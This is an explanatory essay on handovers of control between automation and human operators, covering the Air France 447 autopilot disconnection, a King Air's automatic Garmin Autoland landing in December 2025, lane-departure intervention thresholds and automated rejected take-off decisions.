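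Designers can intervene both when the system is switched on and when the driver has to take over. Under Regulation 157, the system switches on only if the driver is available, the seat belt is fastened, the road and weather are suitable, and the car has detected no faults in its systems. When the driver has to take over, the car must stop any entertainment on its own displays, but this rule does not cover a phone in the driver's hand.

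## Air France 447: the autopilot hands back control without notice

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris switched itself off over the Atlantic. Less than five minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French authority that investigates aviation accidents. It draws heavily on the flight recorders, which lay on the seabed for almost two years.

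The A330's autopilot gave its pilots no time budget, unlike the automated system in a car approved under Regulation 157. The transition was also not interlocked, so the autopilot disconnected without waiting for the pilots to accept control.

### Why the autopilot let go

Aircraft calculate airspeed from two air pressures. Forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes measure total pressure, which rises with speed, while other sensors measure the static pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three Pitot probes, each feeding a separate speed calculation. The autopilot's computers compare the three results and reject any that differs too much from the others. They need at least two valid sources, so the autopilot can keep flying after losing one probe but not after losing two.

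High-altitude clouds can contain large numbers of ice crystals. Most bounce off the aircraft, but some enter the probes. If they enter faster than the heaters can melt them, they block the tube. The measured total pressure then drops towards the static pressure, which lowers the calculated speed. In BEA's example, an A330 cruising at 272 knots would show 97 knots, and its altitude reading would fall by about 300 feet. The blockage generally clears within a minute or two.

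Three probes protect against a fault in one of them, but not against a cloud that ices all three. The pilots' speed displays depended on the same probes, so when the pilots received control, they had lost the same information as the autopilot.

The transition was mandatory under all three definitions. Ice forced the change, the autopilot could no longer determine the airspeed, and a rule in its software required it to disconnect. The transition was also passive in Lu and colleagues' terms, because the automation initiated it and the pilots ended up in control.

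### From disconnection to impact

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330's flight computers normally prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the computers on Flight 447 rejected the speed readings, they switched to a reduced mode called alternate law, which has a stall warning but no stall protection.

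The captain had left to rest eight minutes earlier. Of the two copilots in the cockpit, the less experienced one was flying.

| Time since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An alarm signals that the autopilot is off. The flying copilot says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 5–8 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
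| 31 seconds | The left-hand display shows a valid speed again, 223 knots |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The flying copilot selects full thrust and pulls up |
| About 1 minute | All three speed readings agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stops |
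| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The flying copilot pushes the nose down, and the stall warning starts again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

A gust had tipped the aircraft 8 degrees to the right in the first two seconds. The copilot at the controls tried to correct the roll with large movements of the stick, which in alternate law controlled roll more directly than usual. He also raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute.

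At high altitude, an aircraft can climb that fast only by giving up speed. If it gains height h without gaining energy, its speed falls from v₁ to

v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gh)

An A330 cruising at 35,000 feet moves through the air at about 237 m/s. Climbing 3,000 feet (914 m) would slow it to

√(237² − 2 × 9.81 × 914) ≈ 196 m/s

That is a loss of 17%, before counting the extra drag from the raised nose. The aircraft had little margin, because in cruise only about 1.5 degrees of angle of attack separate normal flight from the stall warning.

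### What the pilots had to work out

The alarm signalled that the autopilot was off. Messages on a screen then showed that the automatic thrust control had disconnected and that the aircraft was in alternate law. Several computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no message reported this. The BEA points out that each system reported only the effects on its own operation.

The copilots still worked out within eleven seconds that they had lost their speed readings. But they did not use the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots turn off the remaining automatic guidance and fly with set values of pitch and thrust. They had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, but in that exercise the speed readings only disagreed, without the many messages that the copilots now faced.

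The screen also showed a maximum speed but no minimum. The BEA thinks this may have helped persuade the flying copilot that the aircraft was going too fast. Later, while the aircraft was stalled, he said he had the impression of "speed", and he cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

After the autopilot disconnected, the flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's main display that show how to steer, vanished and reappeared several times. When it reappeared about 20 seconds after the disconnection, its target was to climb at 6,000 feet a minute instead of holding the original altitude. That target apparently came from the climb the copilot had just caused. In Goodrich and Boer's terms, automation that had given up control was still *suggesting* actions, and during the stall its suggestions conflicted with the need to lower the nose. BEA could not establish whether the copilot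 followed them.

The stall warning misled the crew in another way. To prevent false alarms, the computers ignore the angle-of-attack sensors when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. Once the aircraft was deeply stalled, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped. Pushing the nose down, the correct response, raised the measured speeds and set the warning off again, while pulling up silenced it. At least twice, the flying copilot responded to the warning by pulling up.

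This explains some of the confusion after the captain returned, but not the loss of control. The warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and none of the pilots ever mentioned it.

### Two losses of ability

The autopilot lost its ability to fly the aircraft only briefly. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54, and the right-hand display for at most 61. Two of the three speed sources were valid again within about 42 seconds, so the pilots could probably have switched the autopilot back on just before the continuous stall warning began. By then, however, the aircraft was slow and still climbing, so doing this would hardly have been safe.

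In those same seconds, the crew either lost the ability to control the aircraft or showed that they had never fully had it. Neither copilot had received in-flight training in hand-flying at high altitude. They had practiced stalls in a simulator at around 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). People lose skills they do not use, and an operator who mostly monitors a machine gets little practice in doing its job. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual happens, which calls for more skill than routine work. By this argument, the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training.

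The copilots' working lives fit this description. The one who was flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. An internal Air France review also found that long-haul pilots sometimes had poor handling skills. For hand flying at high altitude, however, BEA's evidence points more to missing training than to faded skills, and flying more landings by hand would not have supplied that training.

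When a machine hands over control because it has lost an ability, its designers assume that the human has that ability. BEA studied 13 other flights on which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the crews mostly held a normal cruising attitude or descended. Every crew kept the aircraft within its limits and later regained use of the autopilot, so in that sense the assumption usually held.

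Designers had written a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied it. Nine of the flights had stall warnings, and crews in such events often thought the warning did not fit the situation. Because the flights ended safely, the procedure looked like an adequate safeguard even though pilots were not using it.

A safe transition therefore requires the receiving actor to be ready, which is a separate condition from the loss of ability that makes the transition mandatory. An actor can accept control without being ready. The flying copilot took the stick at once and announced it, and his colleague acknowledged. HAVEit's test of hands and force would have counted this as a successful handover.

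Under Flemisch's definition, a second transition became mandatory when the copilots could no longer control the aircraft, but there was no obvious actor to receive control. The A330 had no system like the one that landed a King Air by itself in December 2025, and the captain returned too late to understand what had happened. The other copilot briefly took over, but the flying copilot took control back almost immediately, and neither clearly announced that he was taking control.

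### Blaming the crew or the design

BEA does not apportion blame, and its findings can be used to fault either the crew or the aircraft's design and the crew's training. Based on a simulation, BEA attributes the climb mainly to the flying copilot's inputs. It considers his first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand as a startled reaction, but offers only possible explanations for why he kept pulling. It also found that the crew received no message about the airspeed problem, that the flight director was misleading, and that there were gaps in training. BEA thinks other crews could easily have ignored the first stall warning, as this one did.

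The French courts have disagreed too. In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident. An appeals court overturned that ruling in May 2026 and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Airbus plans to appeal, according to Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026).

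The appeal verdict is compatible with BEA's simulation, because a pilot's action can cause a crash without the pilot deserving the blame. Flemisch's ordering of responsibility, authority and ability supports this view, since it would be unfair to hold the copilots responsible for a task nobody had prepared them for. The main difficulty for this view is the 13 other flights, four of them Air France flights, whose crews kept control.

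### What changed

BEA made 41 recommendations, several of which address the handover. It asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to require regular practice of manual flying near the stall, including at high altitude, and to add surprise to simulator training. It recommended studying a dedicated message when the computers detect this kind of failure, a visual stall warning, and a display of the angle of attack. It also asked EASA to review whether flight directors should reappear without the pilots' consent, and whether the stall warning should keep working at very low measured speeds.

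The first changes were to the probes. Air France had fitted the first of its aircraft with a newer model two days before the accident, and replaced the rest by 11 June 2009. EASA then banned the old model from A330s and A340s. That summer, Air France added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed that included high-altitude flight in alternate law and a stall warning. Airbus recommended similar training to airlines in September. In December 2010, EASA told crews not to switch the autopilot back on until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds.

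Better probes make this transition rarer, but they do not prepare pilots for other failures. In December 2014, the crew of an Indonesia AirAsia Airbus A320 mishandled a failure that was not critical in itself. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people on board.

### Let go, hold, or hand over in stages

The BEA did not recommend keeping the autopilot on for longer. Disconnecting it at once makes sense because two iced probes can give matching but false speeds. On seven of the 13 flights, crews switched an autopilot back on during the event, and on two of these it was relying on such speeds. An autopilot using false speeds can move the controls in ways that do not suit the aircraft's real speed.

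However, an aircraft can hold a steady attitude for a short time without airspeed data, because its inertial units measure pitch and bank without using the probes. When BEA simulated the flight without the copilot's stick inputs, the A330's pitch and altitude changed little, although the aircraft gradually rolled to the left. A basic mode that kept the wings level and the pitch constant might have been enough. The simulation covers less than a minute of fairly light turbulence, so it does not show how long such a mode would remain safe.

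The A330 already did something similar with its engines. When the automatic thrust control disconnected, it locked thrust at its current value until a pilot changed it. On Flight 447, the system had just reduced thrust to slow the aircraft slightly, so it locked the engines at 84% of their reference fan speed when level flight needed 95%. A machine that holds a safe state must therefore choose one that can be sustained, and the right values differ between cruise and take-off.

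A staged handover could combine the two approaches. The machine would first report that it had lost reliable airspeed, then hold a suitable pitch and thrust, and disengage only after a pilot had confirmed both taking control and the procedure to follow. It would have to be able to hold them for several minutes, since the longest continuous loss of airspeed on the 13 flights lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds. In most cases the probes would clear before a pilot needed to take over. Pilots would then get even less practice for failures that the machine could not hold through, so training for those failures would become more important.

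## The King Air that landed itself in December 2025

On 20 December 2025, automation took control of a Beechcraft King Air B200 from two pilots who, according to their company, were fit to fly. On Air France 447, by contrast, automation had given control to pilots who could not cope with it. The King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, had Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which can choose an airport, fly there and land without help from anyone on board. The pilots could have cancelled Autoland by pressing a button, but they left it on until the aircraft had stopped on a runway near Denver.

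Garmin designed Autoland to land an aircraft when nobody on board can fly it. The aviation news outlet The Air Current traces the idea to a Learjet that crashed in South Dakota in 1999 after losing cabin pressure. Its pilots had not answered air traffic controllers for nearly four hours, and all six people on board died. Regulators first certified Autoland in 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), but the King Air flight was still the only known emergency in which it had landed an aircraft.

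### How Autoland takes over

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a red button, and the system can also start by itself. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system checks for a response from the pilot before each kind of automatic start. In the table below, the timings for the automatic triggers are for the King Air 200 and come from King Air Magazine (2023). The delay after somebody presses the button varies between aircraft types, and the figure given is from the British Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024).

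| Trigger | What happens before Autoland starts | How the trigger can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Low cabin pressure | The aircraft descends, levels off and waits one minute for the crew to act | The pilots may be wearing oxygen masks |
| No use of the Garmin controls for 20 minutes | Warnings escalate over 90 seconds | On a smooth flight there may be nothing to adjust |
| Erratic flying | The autopilot steadies the aircraft | Turbulence or damage may be the cause |
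| The red button | A delay of up to ten seconds allows cancellation | A passenger may press it by mistake |

The pressure trigger activates when the aircraft is above 20,000 feet and the cabin air becomes as thin as it is at 12,500 feet. The autopilot then turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left, reduces power and descends to 15,000 feet. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, explains that this gives pilots who are short of oxygen a chance to recover before the landing sequence begins.

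Once Autoland is on, it sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a Mayday call. It normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic. The software picks an airport within 200 nautical miles, taking account of runway length, weather, fuel and terrain. It then flies the approach, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands and brakes. On the King Air, it shuts down the engines once the aircraft slows below 5 knots.

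Pilots can cancel Autoland at any time with the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot key on the panel. According to AOPA's *Hands Off*, the display then explains how to restart Autoland, in case a passenger cancelled it by accident.

### The flight from Aspen

The King Air left Aspen, Colorado, at about 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed, based largely on a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The aircraft rapidly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks. The descent mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport.

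A synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" on the tower's frequency, named the runway, and said the aircraft would land in 19 minutes. The aircraft landed safely at about 2:20 p.m.

Buffalo River Aviation said that neither pilot was incapacitated and that they had deliberately left the system on because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and Garmin's system was "all-or-nothing". They monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

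The operator has an interest in defending its crew, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current analysed the flight. But other evidence supports the claim that at least one pilot was conscious. A pilot flying nearby told AIN that he heard a King Air crew member report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask. The local fire service treated nobody at the scene, according to Flying's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*.

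The FAA said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said it was collecting information to decide whether to investigate, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. Neither agency seems to have published findings by early December 2026, so it remains unclear why the cabin lost pressure and when the pilots decided to leave Autoland on.

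### A real emergency and a wrong inference

None of these accounts uses the terms "mandatory" and "discretionary", but the distinction helps separate two changes that happened close together. When the cabin lost pressure, the aircraft had to descend to thicker air. That was mandatory in Goodrich and Boer's original sense, because the environment forced a change in how the aircraft was flown, though not in who flew it. King Air pilots practise an emergency descent in the simulator until it becomes instinctive, according to *Autoland in Practice*, an article by the flight school BGS.

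The second change, Autoland's takeover, depended on the inference that the pilots could no longer fly. Lu and colleagues would call this transition mandatory because a rule in the software required it. Under Flemisch's definition, it would be mandatory if the pilots had lost the ability to fly, but not if the operator is right that they still could.

Autoland cannot directly measure a pilot's ability to fly. Cabin pressure indicates a danger to the pilots, but not whether their masks are protecting them. A lack of input is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a pilot cannot press a button or has decided not to.

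Waiting for better evidence would often take too long. According to BGS, a person at 25,000 feet can think and act usefully without extra oxygen for three to five minutes. The inactivity check on a King Air 200 takes at least 21.5 minutes, so a pilot who lost pressure just after touching the controls could be unconscious for a quarter of an hour before that check started Autoland. The pressure trigger therefore has to begin the descent while the pilots may still be well.

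### What each kind of mistake costs

If the system fails to detect a real incapacity, everyone on board may die, as they did in the Learjet. But AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the pilot of another King Air died of a cardiac arrest during a flight in 2024, and a passenger landed the plane safely.

Automation that takes over from an able pilot usually does much less harm, because the pilot can cancel it. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper by the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, describes a Cirrus jet that hit an unidentified object on approach to Austin, Texas, in September 2024. Autoland activated twice, for ten seconds each time, and the pilot landed the aircraft.

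A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence needs to be. Let p be the probability that the pilot is incapacitated, M the cost of missing a real incapacity and F the cost of taking over from an able pilot. Taking over is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false takeover, the system should take over whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. At that threshold, even a well-designed system will sometimes take over from people who are fine.

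The King Air's two stages make this easier to accept. A descent after a loss of pressure is useful whether or not the pilots are conscious, so it can begin on weak evidence. Landing at an airport the crew did not choose is a much bigger step, and the extra minute gives them a chance to cancel it. However, F is small only if able pilots do cancel, because otherwise a false takeover continues until the plane lands.

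### Deciding not to take control back

Once Autoland was flying, the pilots could take back control or leave it engaged. By the operator's account, the system was working adequately, so a return to manual flying would have been discretionary. The pilots chose not to make that transition. Lu and colleagues' scheme has no category for this decision, even though it determined whether the pilots or Autoland flew the aircraft for the rest of the flight.

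The choice also changed the pilots' job to supervising the automation and intervening if it failed. They could reconsider at any moment until touchdown. Autoland cannot break off a landing and go around, so if another aircraft had strayed onto the runway at the last moment, taking back control would have become mandatory within seconds.

A crew can prepare for that only if they know about the limitation. The Air Current found that the supplement to the King Air's flight manual does not mention it, and that it was unclear whether any operator had formal training for supervising Autoland. Pilots would not learn about it from ordinary flying either, since a pilot who can land an aircraft can normally also abandon the landing. Goodrich and Boer warned about this kind of mismatch in cruise control.

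### Should able pilots leave it on?

Rules and guidance differ on when pilots may use Autoland. The flight manual supplement limits it to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation". Franklin (2021) wrote in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European regulator EASA, that pilots should not use it when they are fully capable of landing. But US rules allow the pilot in command to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires, and the operator relied on that authority. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may also activate the system.

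The best argument for the crew's decision to leave Autoland on is that they could not be sure they were unimpaired. A shortage of oxygen impairs judgement, including a person's judgement of how impaired they are. The pilots did not know why the pressure had failed, and one of them might have become ill later. If they had cancelled Autoland and then passed out, their lives would have depended on the system detecting this and taking over again. Leaving it on avoided that risk and let them monitor the flight instead of flying by hand through ice over mountains.

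Pilots have had a similar debate about the whole-aircraft parachute on Cirrus light aircraft. Some criticised others for using it when they could conceivably have landed normally. Cirrus now credits the parachute with saving 270 lives since 2002, and using it has become accepted. Pilots who expect blame for using an emergency system may wait too long to use it. The comparison is limited because a crew can cancel Autoland once it is active, which is not possible with the parachute.

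The case against is that Autoland's certification assumed an incapacitated crew. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight without a functioning crew has little chance of ending well. Regulators therefore accepted a lower standard of reliability than they require of automatic landing systems on airliners. When the crew is incapacitated, Autoland is worth using as long as it crashes less often than an aircraft with nobody flying it. An able crew needs it to crash less often than they would themselves, which the certification did not need to establish.

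Outsiders cannot easily settle it either, since Straub declined to say which requirements the regulators had relaxed. The safe landing in Colorado adds little evidence, because a system that failed on one landing in ten would still land safely nine times out of ten.

A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* objected that an alert crew could have turned towards lower ground and descended sooner, whereas Autoland took them across the mountains. The reader also suggested that fear might have incapacitated the crew. Nothing published supports that suggestion, and the reader's reconstruction of the flight is unverified. But ability requires more than consciousness. A pilot can be awake but too shaken to fly well, and no pressure sensor would detect that.

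On the facts the operator gives, leaving Autoland on was a reasonable choice for this crew. It would be much harder to justify for a healthy crew in clear weather with a fault they understood. The pilots also took a personal risk. The Air Current expects they would almost certainly have been faulted if the landing had gone wrong, even if they lacked the information to supervise it properly. By Flemisch's ordering, they would then have had more responsibility than ability.

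### What "pilot incapacitation" meant for air traffic control

The FAA's notice instructs controllers to treat Autoland's broadcast as a declaration of emergency and warns that calls to the aircraft may go unanswered. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority advises controllers to assume a medical emergency on board.

The tower controller in Colorado acted much as this guidance suggests. He described the King Air to another pilot as having no radio, held up other traffic, and cleared the King Air to land on any runway in case its crew could hear him. By the time it was two miles from landing, he had closed the airport.

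Most of this would have been necessary even if the broadcast had described the crew correctly. Autoland cannot follow a controller's instructions or detect other aircraft, so it needs a clear path and an empty runway whether or not the pilots are conscious. The Civil Aviation Authority says Autoland also does not respond to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, although IFATCA says it can. The position, runway and landing time were the most important parts of the broadcast for keeping other traffic away. The false description of the crew misled rescuers about what they would find and gave controllers a reason not to expect an answer.

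The pilots had little chance to correct it. While Autoland is on, people on board can transmit only on the emergency frequency, and another pilot recorded one of the King Air's crew saying so. According to IFATCA, controllers in many sectors are not required, or even able, to listen to that frequency. The pilots wanted to keep Autoland on, but they would have had to cancel it to speak directly to the tower.

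Garmin had given less thought to what conscious pilots would need, and says it is now studying the flight for possible improvements. One option would be a button that lets the crew confirm they are awake and regain their choice of radio frequency without switching Autoland off. Until someone pressed it, Autoland could broadcast that the crew's condition was unknown.

Participants in a European research project have suggested a dedicated transponder code for incapacitated pilots, according to IFATCA. Such a code could alert controllers sooner than a voice message, but if the software set it automatically, a crew that was not incapacitated would need a way to change it.

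## When a machine may overrule a capable human: lane departures and rejected take-offs

The pilots of the King Air could have cancelled Autoland at any moment. Other systems leave the human too little time to intervene, or continue despite the human's input. Their designers have to decide when a machine may act before, or even against, a person who is awake, trained and at the controls. Researchers have analysed this question in particular detail for cars that drift out of their lane and for airliners that lose an engine during take-off.

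### Time to lane crossing

A driver who reaches for a bottle may let the car drift towards the edge of its lane. Goodrich and Boer (2000) design a system that can either warn the driver or take at least partial control of the steering. The system is a form of response automation, which starts itself, so its designers have to specify exactly when it may start.

The article bases the decision on time to lane crossing, which is the time until the edge of the car reaches the lane boundary if the driver does not change the steering angle. In the article's dimensions, a car 1.45 m wide in the middle of a lane 3.65 m wide has 1.10 m of free space on each side. If it drifts sideways at a steady 0.4 m/s, the time to lane crossing is 1.10 / 0.4 = 2.75 seconds.

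Experiments suggest that drivers use this quantity to judge when to correct their steering, which should make a system based on it easier to understand. But the calculation assumes that the driver will do nothing, so it overstates the danger when an attentive driver is about to steer back. Goodrich and Boer say that a system able to infer what the driver is doing should use that information too.

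### Putting the burden of proof on the machine

The system may act only if the expected gain in safety outweighs the expected cost to the driver's autonomy. Goodrich and Boer describe this as placing the burden of proof on the automation. The rule has the same form as their test for a driver's skills, with safety as accuracy and interference as liability:

μ_A(u, τ) ≥ b · μ_L(u, τ)

Here u is a warning or an intervention, τ is the time to lane crossing, and b is the weight given to the driver's autonomy.

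The expected gain from a warning depends on two opposing effects. An early warning gives the driver more time to respond, but it has less to do with what the car is doing at that moment, so it is less likely to prompt a correction. The article makes the benefit of extra time grow in proportion to τ and the likelihood of a useful response fall exponentially. The gain is then proportional to

τ × e^(−τ/4)

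which is greatest at four seconds. That figure comes from evidence that most drivers take between 1.5 and 4 seconds to respond to something unexpected. For an intervention the gain is greatest at two seconds, because a controller that constantly monitors the road needs no time to notice the problem, and the driver should have a chance to react to a warning first.

The penalty for interfering rises with the square of τ multiplied by the probability of a false alarm. That probability also rises with τ, because predictions further ahead are less certain. An intervention always carries a larger penalty than a warning at the same moment, so the system never intervenes when a warning would improve safety more, even if the safety gain from intervening exceeds its penalty.

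With values taken from earlier research, the rule justifies a warning below 2.03 seconds and an intervention below 1.01 seconds. For the car drifting at 0.4 m/s, events would unfold like this:

| Time since the drift began | Distance to the lane edge | Time to lane crossing | Justified action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.10 m | 2.75 s | None |
| 0.72 s | 0.81 m | 2.03 s | Warning |
| 1.74 s | 0.40 m | 1.01 s | Intervention |
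| 2.75 s | 0 m | 0 s | Too late to prevent the departure |

The warning and the intervention both come much later than they would if safety were the only concern. Drivers take 2.5 seconds on average to respond to an unexpected situation, so a warning 2.03 seconds before the car leaves the lane would be too late for an average driver. The automation would have to intervene for most distracted drivers, and the warning would mainly give quick ones a chance to keep control. An earlier warning would help more of them, but Goodrich and Boer note that many people regularly drive within 2.03 seconds of leaving the lane.

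They also calculated the thresholds from a computer model of a skilled driver, choosing b to keep false alarms fairly rare. Warnings then began at 0.76 seconds and interventions at 0.61 seconds. The probability of falsely warning an attentive driver was 6.9%, and of falsely intervening, 3.7%. The 0.15 seconds between the two thresholds is too short for anyone to respond to the warning.

A driver who dislikes the system can have a higher b, and at an extreme value the system never acts. At the other extreme, a driver who doesn't mind interference gets constant warnings. Even then, in the version based on the driver model, the system cannot take the wheel before 1.57 seconds, because until then a warning helps more and interferes less.

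Goodrich and Boer did not test the design on human drivers, and they do not call its interventions mandatory or discretionary. Under the ability-based definition, an intervention is mandatory if the driver is too distracted to correct the drift in time. If the driver is deliberately crossing the line to avoid a pothole, the automation does not need to take control, but the time to lane crossing may be the same in both cases.

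### Stopping or continuing a take-off

When an engine fails during the take-off run, airline pilots have even less time to decide what to do, and the stakes are much higher. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise to continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing. V1 varies with factors such as the aircraft's weight, the weather and the length of the runway.

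The rule is simple, but Inagaki points out that pilots have only one or two seconds to apply it. In that time they must recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. At 150 knots an aircraft covers about 77 m of runway every second. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure, and a faulty sensor can raise a false alert. When Inagaki published his analysis in 2000, pilots were still rejecting some take-offs inappropriately every year and running off the end of the runway.

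His model compares the expected losses from different ways of deciding after an alert. It allows for false alerts and for pilots who misunderstand the situation or cannot make up their minds, and it assigns a cost to each wrong or late decision. It leads to a different holder of authority at different speeds:

| Speed when the alert sounds | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
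| Between the two extremes | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | The computer, if the pilot might hesitate |

A much simpler calculation with invented figures shows why speed matters. Suppose a computer stops the aircraft after every alert, including the 10% that are false. The pilot recognises every false alert, but hesitates too long after 5% of all alerts. The computer is then the better decision-maker if

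0.05 × cost of a late decision > 0.10 × cost of a needless stop

At low speed, neither a late decision nor a needless stop does much harm, because the aircraft has plenty of runway left. If each counts as a loss of one unit, the pilot's expected loss is 0.05 and the computer's is 0.10, so the pilot should decide. Close to V1, a late decision may send the aircraft off the end of the runway. If it then counts as a loss of 100 units and a needless stop as 10, the pilot's expected loss is 5 and the computer's is 1, so the computer should decide.

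Inagaki proves, within his model, that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The argument for letting the computer decide near V1 depends on pilots sometimes hesitating. For a particular aircraft, the speed at which authority should pass to the computer depends on how often sensors fail and pilots hesitate. These rates are hard to measure because engine failures at the critical moment are so rare.

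Although Inagaki does not use the term, handing the decision to the computer near V1 fits the definition of a mandatory transition based on ability, since even a skilled pilot may not have enough time to decide. But the computer would have to take over before anyone knew whether the pilot would hesitate, so it would overrule some pilots who would have made the right decision in time.

### Better advice instead of a transfer of authority

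Another option is to leave the decision with the pilot but make it easier. A pilot who sees the message "Engine failure" still has to interpret it, because it calls for stopping if the aircraft is below V1 and continuing if it is above. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a display reading "Go" or "Abort" was more effective than the message.

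Advice to abort a take-off may be correct at one moment and dangerous a second later. Inagaki and colleagues argue that this could affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves. They tested a display that showed how quickly the advice was expiring.

According to Inagaki, the experiments found that decisions were less accurate when only the display was improved, with clearer messages, than when the pilot and automation traded authority according to the situation. This supports the model, although an experiment can reproduce the time pressure of an engine failure better than it can reproduce the fear.

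Aircraft already limit what pilots can decide during take-off by delaying some alarms, without taking over the controls. Inagaki gives the example of a fire alarm that stays silent until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until some time has passed after V1, such as 25 seconds. The designers judged in advance that an alarm during this period would do more harm than good. The pilots keep full authority over the aircraft but do not know about the fire until the alarm sounds.

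### Acting for the driver and stopping the driver

Inagaki and Sheridan apply similar reasoning to machines that take authority on their own initiative more generally. In their example of the distracted driver who fails to brake, the car can sound a warning or brake by itself. The probabilities of avoiding a crash are

warning: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

automatic braking: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

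If the car detects 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, and drivers respond properly to 80% of warnings, then warnings prevent 75% of crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%. Automatic braking can never do worse than warnings on this measure, because it does not depend on the driver's response. The calculation assumes that the brakes work and that the car applies them in time.

False alarms are equally likely with a system that only warns and one that brakes automatically, but they do more harm with automatic braking because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Waiting longer before deciding would make false alarms rarer, but the delay is a greater drawback for a system that only warns because it leaves drivers less time to respond.

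Their other example is a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. Here the machine would have to stop the driver from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish "hard" protection, which temporarily ignores the driver's steering, from "soft" protection, which makes the wheel stiffer but lets a determined driver push through. Hard protection prevents the most collisions when the computer is right, but it blocks a safe lane change when the computer is wrong.

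In simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. The computer never made a mistake, so false alarms cannot explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that prevents them from doing what they want.

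Military pilots already have a system of the more acceptable kind. Inagaki describes combat aircraft that warn the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot responds vigorously, the computer does nothing more. Otherwise it takes control and pulls up. This resembles the lane-departure design, but a pilot has far less reason to fly into the ground on purpose than a driver has to cross a white line.

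### Why the human might need the final say

The first good reason for humans to keep final authority is that false alarms are frequent in ordinary use, because a car spends far more time in safe situations than in dangerous ones. Suppose one situation in 10,000 calls for emergency braking and the car mistakes only 0.1% of safe situations for dangerous ones. With the detection rates above, it would brake needlessly about ten times for every time it braked correctly. Drivers can limit the damage if they are able to override the braking. Otherwise, they will probably want to switch the system off.

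A machine may also misinterpret what the human is trying to do. In 1994 an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) lists conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot among the contributing causes. Inagaki explains that the pilot had accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb away. He then decided to land anyway but did not cancel the command correctly. As he pushed the aircraft down, the autopilot treated his force as a disturbance and applied a stronger force to make the aircraft climb.

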